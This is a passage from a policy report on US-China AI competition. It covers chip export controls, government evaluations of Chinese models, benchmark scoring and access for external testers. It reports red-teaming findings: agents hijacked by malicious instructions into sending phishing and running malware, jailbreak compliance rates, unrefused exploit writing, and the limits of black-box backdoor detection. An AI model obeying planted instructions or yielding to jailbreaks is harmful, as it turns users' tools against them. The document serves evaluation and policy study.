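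Export law can also apply inside the United States. If an American company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the foreigner's country of citizenship or permanent residence. Permanent residents of the United States and refugees are exempt. Two engineers with the same degree and the same job may therefore have different access because one is Chinese and the other is French. This conflicts with Merton's rule on careers more directly than anything in the chip controls. BIS exempted deemed exports from the new chip controls in 2022, apparently because it saw that including them would harm American companies, so Chinese engineers in California could keep designing chips that their employers could not sell to China.

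Some members of Congress want to restrict joint research itself. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would bar Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese institutions and ban imports of Chinese AI technology. Read literally, the import ban could make it a crime for an American safety researcher to download a Chinese open-weight model and test it. The Senate referred the bill to a committee, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

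The SAFE Research Act got further. It would deny federal research money to scientists who had recently worked with people at certain Chinese institutions, even if they had only co-written a paper. The House passed it in September 2025 as part of its defence bill for 2026, but negotiators left it out of the final law that December. The three chip measures that Scott has now endorsed do not restrict joint research.

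Hawley's bill would do far more damage to shared evaluation than the chip controls do. An American laboratory can test a Chinese model without selling China chips, but not if the law forbids it to obtain the model.

### The case for the controls

Supporters of the controls point to military use. A chip that trains a model to write software can also train one to find weaknesses in an enemy's networks, and BIS cannot tell from Washington what a data centre in Inner Mongolia is being used for, so the controls cover civilian AI as well. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the November rule's aim of making it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for advanced AI.

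The second argument is that if China gets less computing power, the United States may keep its lead for longer and have more time to make its own systems safe. China seems to be short of chips. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that both of China's sources of Nvidia computing power, rentals abroad and the weaker chips that the rules allow, are running short. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

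None of this shows how much computing power China would have without the controls, but Liang's complaints suggest that they have some effect. The claim that a longer lead makes AI safer is weaker, because a leading company may use the extra months either to test its models more carefully or to build the next one.

Controls may also help in negotiations, because China wants the chips. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China. It allowed them again in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal over Chinese rare earth magnets. The H20 evidently had some bargaining value. But a government can only trade a control away once, and doing so gives up the extra lead time the control provided. If officials tell Congress that a chip is too dangerous to sell and then allow its sale in exchange for magnets, they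 will also find it harder to persuade anyone that the next ban is about security.

### The case against

The controls help Huawei, which makes its own AI chips, by keeping its strongest competitor, Nvidia, from selling much in China. Opponents conclude that the United States is helping to create the industry it fears. They are partly right, but China was subsidising its chipmakers long before 2022, and in 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip even though Washington allowed it. Without the controls, China would probably still have built up its own industry, but more slowly and while using more Nvidia chips.

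A separate Chinese chip industry would also make AI development in China harder to observe. American officials can now ask Nvidia how many chips it sold and to whom, but they could not ask Huawei. This would make it harder to verify a future limit on training by counting chips.

Smuggling weakens the controls too. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China, according to Faisal. Downing reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips has surged to $2.8 million. Opponents of the controls can point to this as proof that chips get through, but the price would not have risen so much if smugglers could meet demand, so it is also evidence that the controls partly work.

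Renting access to chips was the easier way around the controls, and it was mostly legal. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) names Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims in the new rule about the legality of such earlier arrangements to be contestable.

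The last objection is that the controls damage trust. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing condemned the three chip measures when congressional leaders moved to add them to the defence bill in July. Governments routinely condemn measures aimed at them, so this shows little more than that China dislikes the controls. Whether the lost trust also affects the testing of AI systems is a separate question.

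### Do the controls undermine shared evaluation?

Controls on chips could interfere with evaluation by making people judge a rival's claims less fairly, by leaving safety researchers without the computing power to repeat tests, or by spoiling the talks in which governments might agree to test together. The evidence for these three effects differs a great deal.

No study seems to have measured whether export controls make evaluators harsher on foreign models. The nearest evidence is from the First World War, when relations between rival nations were far worse than they are now. Even then, ignorance of enemy research seems to have mattered more than prejudice against it. That gives some reason to expect that controls alone would not bias evaluators much.

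CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, belongs to the same department as BIS, which restricts chip sales to China. A finding that Chinese models are either dangerous or falling behind would support the controls. Van der Vink and Paine complained about a similar arrangement in the dispute over Soviet nuclear tests. This conflict of interest gives Chinese readers a fair reason to want to see the test and repeat it, though it is not evidence that the result is biased.

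Researchers could settle part of this by giving graders the same answers from a model, telling half the graders that the model is Chinese and half that it is American, and comparing the scores. This would detect national bias, but showing that the export controls caused it would require another comparison, perhaps between graders who had just read about the controls and graders who had not.

An open-weight model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter takes one byte. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them can just hold the model, and sixteen can run it comfortably. A Chinese laboratory that rented 700 H200s abroad, a number below the new threshold, could run more than forty copies at once. That is plenty for asking a model thousands of dangerous questions and grading the answers, and probably enough for many tests in which researchers retrain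 a model to see whether that removes its safeguards.

Repeating a developer's entire training run, however, can take tens of thousands of chips. A researcher might want to repeat one to check a claim that a certain training method makes models deceptive. But hardly any safety group in the United States could afford it either, so the controls are not the main obstacle.

The limit could still affect small groups. BIS adds up the computing power that a data centre provides to all its Chinese customers, so a university that wants sixteen chips may be competing with a large company for the same allowance. Nvidia has also introduced a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota for its partners abroad, according to Downing. A cautious operator might find it simplest to turn away every Chinese customer, much as the NeurIPS lawyers applied a broader list than they had to. Inside China, researchers who test models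 compete for scarce chips with colleagues who build models and bring in the money.

All this is plausible, but no Chinese safety group seems to have reported publicly that it gave up a replication because of the controls. That is only weak evidence that the controls haven't prevented replications, since a group that never had the chips would not have started one. If the problem is real, BIS could easily fix it by exempting small amounts of computing power for safety tests. It is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

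Having more chips would not let a tester in Shanghai examine a closed model, because the developer keeps it on its own computers. The companies' own bans on Chinese users have been a bigger barrier than export law. According to Wiley, BIS has historically held that a foreigner who uses software on an American server, without being able to download it, has not received an export. The control on model weights might have become a serious legal barrier to giving foreign testers a closed model, but BIS has now abolished that control.

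There is more evidence on how export controls affect talks, but it is mixed. Export controls have blocked cooperation on verification before, as with the seismic station planned for Obninsk. China has also cut off talks over other grievances, as in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

Chip controls have not stopped the US and Chinese governments from talking. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi Jinping during their September meeting, and American and Chinese officials still held a dialogue on AI in November, the month the remote-access rule took effect. The talks might have achieved more without the controls, but China might also have had less reason to take part.

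Export controls may do the clearest harm to the tools needed to verify an AI agreement. If the United States and China agreed to limit large training runs, each would want to know where the other's chips were, and location tracking could help. But the Chip Security Act would introduce tracking as a way for one country to police the other. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed such tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a "backdoor" for spying or remote shutdown. Nvidia denied it. An American official who later proposes the same tracking as a neutral way to verify an agreement will have trouble convincing that regulator.

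## The US government's tests of Chinese AI models

Sanctions and chip controls affect who can do AI research. The US government also tests the models this research produces through CAISI, its AI testing unit, which has published evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025. Chinese developers often release their models' weights, so American testers have seldom needed permission to test them.

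CAISI's best-known conclusion is that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, was about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI seems to have measured honestly, but the size of the gap depends a good deal on which tests it chose, and outsiders cannot run one of the most important tests.

### From DeepSeek to Kimi K3

CAISI began with DeepSeek, whose cheap R1 model had shaken the American technology industry in January 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The performance gap was widest in software engineering and cyberattack skills, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best at 35 per cent lower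 cost.

DeepSeek's models did worse than American ones on security. CAISI ran AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, in a simulated environment and tried to divert them with malicious instructions. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow these instructions, and hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

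In December 2025 CAISI published a shorter evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI considered Kimi the most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American models at cyber and programming tasks. On one cyber test Kimi solved 40 per cent of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent. On one of the two mathematics tests, however, Kimi scored highest of the seven models tested, with 93.1 per cent to GPT-5's 91.8.

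The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro followed on 1 May 2026, and in July CAISI reported on GLM-5.2, by the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, about level with an American model from the previous December. The testers tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks, and none worked. GLM-5.2 also refused most requests with an openly malicious cyber purpose. But it never refused when the testers gave it ten tasks that involved writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) without stating a malicious purpose.

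CAISI then assessed Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, with the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. The two bodies published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

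US government testers told Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 had averaged 11 steps, and the most capable American models 28.5. The network had no defenders and the test didn't penalize models for setting off alarms, so a well-guarded company would be much harder to attack.

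ExploitBench is a public test that uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on it and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits, but it never achieved the most serious kind, which is running arbitrary code on the target. The best models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

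CAISI's own report two weeks earlier had given GLM-5.2 only 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9. Neither document explains the difference, which may come from how the testers ran the benchmark. The difference is about a third of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2, so small gaps between models tested by different teams do not mean much.

### How CAISI turns many tests into one score

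CAISI combines its benchmarks with a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations. The method gives every model an ability, θ, and every task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The chance that a model answers a question correctly depends only on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and when the two are equal the model succeeds half the time. CAISI uses software to estimate the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole record of successes and failures. This lets CAISI compare models that took different tests, since it can attribute a low score to hard questions if other models also did badly on them.

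CAISI reports each model's ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10 to the power of 460/400, or about 14. On a task that V4 solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, a 93 per cent chance of success.

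The same 460 points make less difference to the percentages when a task is very easy:

| DeepSeek V4's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
| --- | --- |
| 10 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 93 per cent |
| 97 per cent | 99.8 per cent |

An examination that nearly everyone passes cannot show who is much better, and several of CAISI's mathematics tests have become examinations of that kind.

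The formula also assumes that models differ only in how much of one general ability they have, which is not quite true of real models. In the GLM-5.2 report, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 87 per cent to 81 on one programming test and lost by 61 to 78 on another. No single pair of abilities can produce both results. The overall score is a kind of average that depends on which tests CAISI includes. CAISI gives a margin of 28 points either way for both V4 and GPT-5.5, but this reflects uncertainty in fitting the scores, not in the choice of tests.

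### Is DeepSeek V4 eight months behind?

By DeepSeek's own data, V4 was about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek and CAISI mostly used different tests, and CAISI's results varied greatly between tests. GPT-5.4 mini, in the last column, is a smaller and cheaper American model.

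| Test | Are the questions public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 | Gap in points | GPT-5.4 mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 96% | 0 | 93% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 97% | 3 | 90% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 99% | 96% | 3 | 92% |
| FrontierScience | Yes | 79% | 74% | 5 | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 90% | 6 | 87% |
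| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Yes | 81% | 74% | 7 | 73% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Only a few outsiders may have seen them | 79% | 46% | 33 | No result |
| PortBench (programming) | No | 78% | 44% | 34 | 41% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Yes | 71% | 32% | 39 | 32% |

V4 nearly matches GPT-5.5 on the public tests of science, mathematics and programming. It is far behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. In PortBench, a model must rewrite a working program in another programming language.

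Contamination could explain why DeepSeek V4 did well on SWE-Bench Verified and badly on PortBench. Public test questions and their answers circulate online and can get into training data, by accident or on purpose. A model may then repeat an answer from its training data instead of working it out. A held-out benchmark such as PortBench prevents this by keeping its questions private.

But GPT-5.4 mini shows almost the same pattern. It scored within a point of V4 on SWE-Bench Verified and within three points on PortBench. Either both companies' models were trained on the public questions, or PortBench is better at separating strong models from middling ones. Neither explanation gives a reason to accuse DeepSeek in particular of cheating.

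The cyber test result also fits poorly with the contamination explanation. V4's largest deficit is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built from a university's hacking puzzles and describes in its GLM-5.2 report as public. If V4's training had included the answers, the gap should have been smaller. CAISI estimated V4's score of 32 per cent from only part of the test, so that figure is less certain than the others.

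The other explanation is CAISI's choice of tests. CAISI gives each of five fields equal weight, regardless of how many tests it contains. Mathematics has three tests with small gaps, while cyber and abstract reasoning have one each, both with very large gaps. The three tests with large gaps therefore carry about half of the weight in V4's score, although they are a third of the tests. This is reasonable for an agency worried about cyberattacks, but someone who wanted a model for scientific work could fairly put V4 much closer to the frontier.

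CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance instead of picking them by their results, which is what Merton meant by "preestablished" criteria. But the evaluation mentions this in only one sentence and doesn't include a dated list that outsiders could check. CAISI also used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond to make sure the model was running properly. When it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt written by Z.ai because scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

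CAISI also found that DeepSeek's V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the only comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more. CAISI had found the opposite for DeepSeek's earlier models, so it seems to have reported costs regardless of which country they favoured.

The tests still have two weaknesses. CAISI treated the models equally by running them all with the same simple agent software, but that software may suit some models better than others. CAISI also notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

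The other weakness concerns the private questions. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI ran the Chinese models on servers it controlled but reached the American models through online services. If it handled PortBench this way every time, the questions have passed through systems run by American developers or their cloud partners, but never through a Chinese developer's. There is no sign that any company kept the questions or trained on them, but CAISI could reassure Chinese readers by letting an institute in a third country run PortBench or write a similar test.

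### Other estimates of the gap

UK AISI has also measured the gap with its own tests, though only for cyber abilities. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 performed like closed models that were four to seven months older. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, the American model it had also matched on CAISI's cyber score. AISI used different tasks from CAISI and got much the same result, though this will not convince everyone in Beijing, because Britain is an American ally. AISI thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it had not tuned its methods to them.

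Epoch AI, an American research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023. That is close to CAISI's figure for V4.

Other estimates, given in percentages, make the gap sound much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 put the best American model 1.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in February 2025, on a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, found a gap of 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

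| Source of the estimate | Date | Basis | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, for V4 | April 2026 | Tests that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI, for V4 | May 2026 | Nine tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, for GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Nine tests in four fields | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, for V4 and GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Cyber tests only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | January 2026 | An index of many tests | 7 months on average since 2023 |
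| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | Overall performance | 6 per cent |

The scores that CAISI and the voting leaderboard use have no natural zero, so percentages are a poor way to compare them. V4's score of 800 is 37 per cent below GPT-5.5's 1260. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every score, none of its predictions would change, but V4 would be only 20 per cent behind. A gap in months avoids this problem because it measures how long ago an American company reached the same level. It does not predict how long a Chinese company will need to reach the current American level.

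China's apparent two-month gain on the United States between CAISI's May and July figures may be partly due to a change in the tests. The July report left out abstract reasoning, in which V4 had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, and that omission alone could make the next leading Chinese model look closer. The British figures, which show the gap narrowing since 2025, are better evidence of a real trend.

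### Adversary AI and party talking points

When CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation appeared, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick praised it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". MeriTalk, an American news site about government technology, contrasted his remarks with CAISI's disclaimer, in which the agency declined to assert that any model was superior "on any specific task or in general".

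The hijacking results justified caution with DeepSeek's models, but not distrust of AI simply because it is foreign. Lutnick violated Merton's rule by generalizing from one company to all foreigners. Ten months later, GLM-5.2 withstood every publicly available attack that CAISI tried, although the American closed models still did better against attacks that CAISI's software kept refining. A user who had followed Lutnick's advice would have ruled out GLM-5.2 because of DeepSeek's mistakes.

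The government has since renamed CAISI and included this wording in the agency's official tasks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among them assessing "U.S. and adversary" systems, looking for hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems and ensuring American "dominance" of international standards. An agency with these aims can still measure a rival's model accurately, as American seismologists did with Soviet bombs, but a foreign government could hardly accept it as a neutral judge.

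President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also directed CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. In the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" answers to politically sensitive questions as the American models did, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

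CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking a larger set of questions in four languages. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A tester who worked only in English would have concluded that the model was nearly free of censorship.

CAISI gave American models the same questions, so it treated the models equally in that respect. But the questions tested only for the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and the order did not require a matching set about the American government's. The results can show how often a model repeats Beijing's narratives, but not whether Chinese models are more politically biased than American ones, because a model that repeated Washington's narratives every time would get a perfect score.

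### Directors and unpublished reports

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. On 13 August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick that Collin Burns had been "ousted" as head of CAISI in April after four days (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Burns had worked for Anthropic, and Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility to that company. The next director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Khanna called this a resignation in one place and cited reports of a removal in another. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over temporarily.

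Khanna also asked about reports that someone had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments of models, and that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. Citing *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results about propaganda and censorship. CAISI's V4 evaluation and GLM-5.2 report support the complaint, since neither has a section on the subject.

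Very little of this affects CAISI's published scores. Lutnick's remarks came after the DeepSeek tests and could not have changed their results. V4's score does not include the political questions that CAISI asked. CAISI tested V4 in the month that Burns left, but nothing suggests that the dismissal altered a score. The dismissal could still do harm later if staff start to worry about which results their superiors want.

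Blocking publication is more serious because it can mislead readers even when every published number is correct. If CAISI tested ten Chinese models and officials released only the five worst results, China would seem further behind than it was. If they released only the five most alarming results about cyberattacks, China would seem more dangerous than it was. Outsiders can't correct for this unless they know which tests CAISI has run.

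The published record shows no clear sign of bias in either direction. CAISI released findings that V4 was cheap, that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking and that the best Chinese model was catching up. NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 report on 17 July, though CAISI had dated it 8 July. The report includes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it that day. A nine-day delay is hardly suppression, and the report was fairly good news for Z.ai. CAISI could remove much of the doubt by announcing each evaluation when it begins and later either publishing the result or explaining why it can't.

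### Chinese responses and a check from Japan

Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot seems to have published a detailed reply to CAISI. Chinese state media have mostly emphasised other figures. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap had fallen to about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. This does not contradict CAISI, because a 3 per cent gap on one scale may correspond to a lag of several months on another.

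Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2 were easier to test. The company said the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but the model scored only 42 per cent on PortBench, well below the 60 per cent of the older Opus 4.6. Because PortBench is private, Z.ai cannot repeat the test. Chinese laboratories do their own safety tests, however, and could repeat the public parts of CAISI's evaluations.

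Z.ai and CAISI were closer to agreement about the next model, GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned on 14 August that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. The warning needed an outside check because it was also good advertising for the model.

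CAISI published an assessment on 17 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but on this point they are only relaying CAISI's finding.

Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). So the Chinese developer, the American government and a Japanese institute all considered GLM-5.3 unusually capable at cyberattacks. The Japanese testers could check this without permission from Beijing or Washington because Z.ai had put the weights online.

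## Testing closed models from outside the developer's country

Chinese testers cannot download the strongest American models the way Japan's testers could download GLM-5.3. They can only use the public service, if the developer will sell to them, or ask the developer for better access.

Both American and Chinese companies release some models openly and keep others closed. Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models, while Alibaba and ByteDance keep some of their best models closed. But American testers can usually download a leading Chinese model and retrain it or examine its internals, whereas Chinese testers can learn only as much about the leading American models as the developers allow.

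### What each kind of access can check

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. Testers with black-box access send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the calculations inside the model and retrain it on their own data. White-box access lets them see and change everything inside the model.

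Testers with black-box access may use the same version of a model as ordinary customers. The developer has trained this version to refuse dangerous requests and often adds filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers. The developer can also give testers a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and switch off the filters.

| Access | A claim it can test | What it leaves open |
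| --- | --- | --- |
| Public service | "Our safeguards stop ordinary users from getting this answer" | Whether the model knows the answer |
| Safeguards removed | "The model does not know how to do this" | Whether retraining or a secret trigger would bring the ability out |
| Weights | "Retraining the model will not give it this ability" | What the developer trained it on, and how well the filters on the public service work |

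If a customer asks a model for help building a weapon and it refuses, the refusal shows only that the safeguards worked on that question, not that the model cannot help anyone build one. If the helpful-only version tries and fails, that is some evidence that the model lacks the skill, though a cleverer question might have succeeded. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off.

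Testers with poor access to a model can refute a safety claim much more easily than they can confirm it. If an American company says its model won't provide weapons recipes, a tester in Shanghai with an ordinary account can prove it wrong by getting one usable recipe. If the tester finds none after a month, the company may be right, or the tester may have missed one.

Rare answers are hard to find by asking questions alone. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester has to repeat the question about 3,000 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. With grey-box access, the tester can see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word and use these probabilities to estimate how likely a rare answer is. Developers hesitate to reveal them because a competitor can use them to work out a model's size and structure.

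Outside testers can't check everything about a model from its weights alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts training data, source code and the developer's own test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. If DeepSeek claimed to have removed papers on deadly viruses from its training data, an American with a copy of the weights could test what the model knows about viruses, but couldn't confirm which papers DeepSeek had removed.

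Even testers whom developers welcome get less access than they would like. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. When METR, an American evaluation group, wanted to know whether its findings about an OpenAI model matched the company's own, OpenAI stated that they did not conflict. A Chinese institute treated the same way would still have to rely on developers' word for much of what it wanted to know.

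### Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests

Chinese researchers have tested American models anyway. The best-known attempt is *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. It covers 18 models: nine American, eight Chinese and one French. The testers could download 13 of them, and they reached the other five, which belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over the internet.

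The tests covered seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and models that copy themselves. The framework behind them has two thresholds. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one that crosses the red line should not be developed or released further until the developer has reduced the risk.

No model crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow lines for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed the one for persuasion. For the persuasion test, the laboratory recruited 8,913 people for conversations in which a model tried to change their minds about subjects such as nuclear energy.

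Biology was harder to judge. BioLP-Bench tests whether a model can find a mistake deliberately put into a laboratory procedure. ProtocolQA contains questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. SOSBench contains dangerous requests that a model should refuse.

| Model | BioLP-Bench, correct | ProtocolQA, correct | SOSBench biology, refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts | 38% | 79% | No result |
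| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 45% | 65% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 45% | 64% | 88% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 30% | 73% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 37% | 69% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21% | 77% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11% | 48% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 19% | 63% | 19% |

The testers set a yellow line for laboratory skills at an error rate of 41.3 per cent, the average of the experts' rates on the first two tests (61.6 and 21 per cent). A model with a lower error rate would be a better troubleshooter than the experts. o4-mini came closest, with an average of 45 per cent. But the testers had made little effort to draw out each model's best performance, so they could not rule out that some models would have crossed the line with more effort.

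A Chinese state-backed institute found that DeepSeek-V3 refused about one dangerous biology request in eight, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused nearly all of them. The institute published this about China's most celebrated AI company, which is good evidence that its testers did not relax their standards for a Chinese developer. Some American models also did badly on a set of openly harmful chemistry questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 4 per cent of them and OpenAI's GPT-4o 10 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.

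In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the tests with newer models. They gave AI agents 32 simulated targets to attack, some with a single weakness and others with several linked computers or a working firewall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.335 out of 1, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 0.280 and Alibaba's closed model Qwen3-max at 0.190. No model completed the longest attack, which required breaking into one network and using it to enter another.

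According to the update's text, no model got past any of the firewalls, but its table of scores gives three models credit for beating one firewall in three. Firewalls count for a fifth of the total, so removing that credit would lower Claude Sonnet 4.5's score to about 0.27 and GPT-5.2's to about 0.21, without changing the order of the top three. Outsiders could resolve the contradiction by rerunning the tests, at least on the models they can download.

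### How independent the agreement was

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI that the laboratory's 2025 findings "rhyme with those that come out of Western labs". *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) cites his remark as a sign that China now takes extreme risks seriously. The laboratory tested Anthropic's models, among others, and they did rather well, which gives Clark a reason to favor the findings, but other evidence supports him.

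CAISI found that DeepSeek's models complied with far more malicious requests than American models did. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* compares two more sources. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in China, rates 47 frontier models on ability and safety, and Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI studies how easily people can get round a model's refusals. Both found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the safest, Google's and xAI's less safe, and Chinese models less safe still. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, most of the difference between the two countries disappears, so the gap seems to come from those two companies more than from anything American developers have in common.

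Shanghai's testers and the developers also reached similar conclusions about biological weapons. The testers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line. By then Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, partly as a precaution, and OpenAI had rated its ChatGPT Agent "High" for biological and chemical ability.

But the agreement was only partly independent. The laboratory's testers cite both company decisions, so they knew what the Americans had concluded. Several of their biology tests came from Western researchers. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that they also used Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software. Sharing tests and software makes the results easier to compare, but a Western test that exaggerates the danger will also do so in Shanghai. Evernden and Marsh had a better check on Soviet explosions because they could compare two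 kinds of wave that the rock affected differently.

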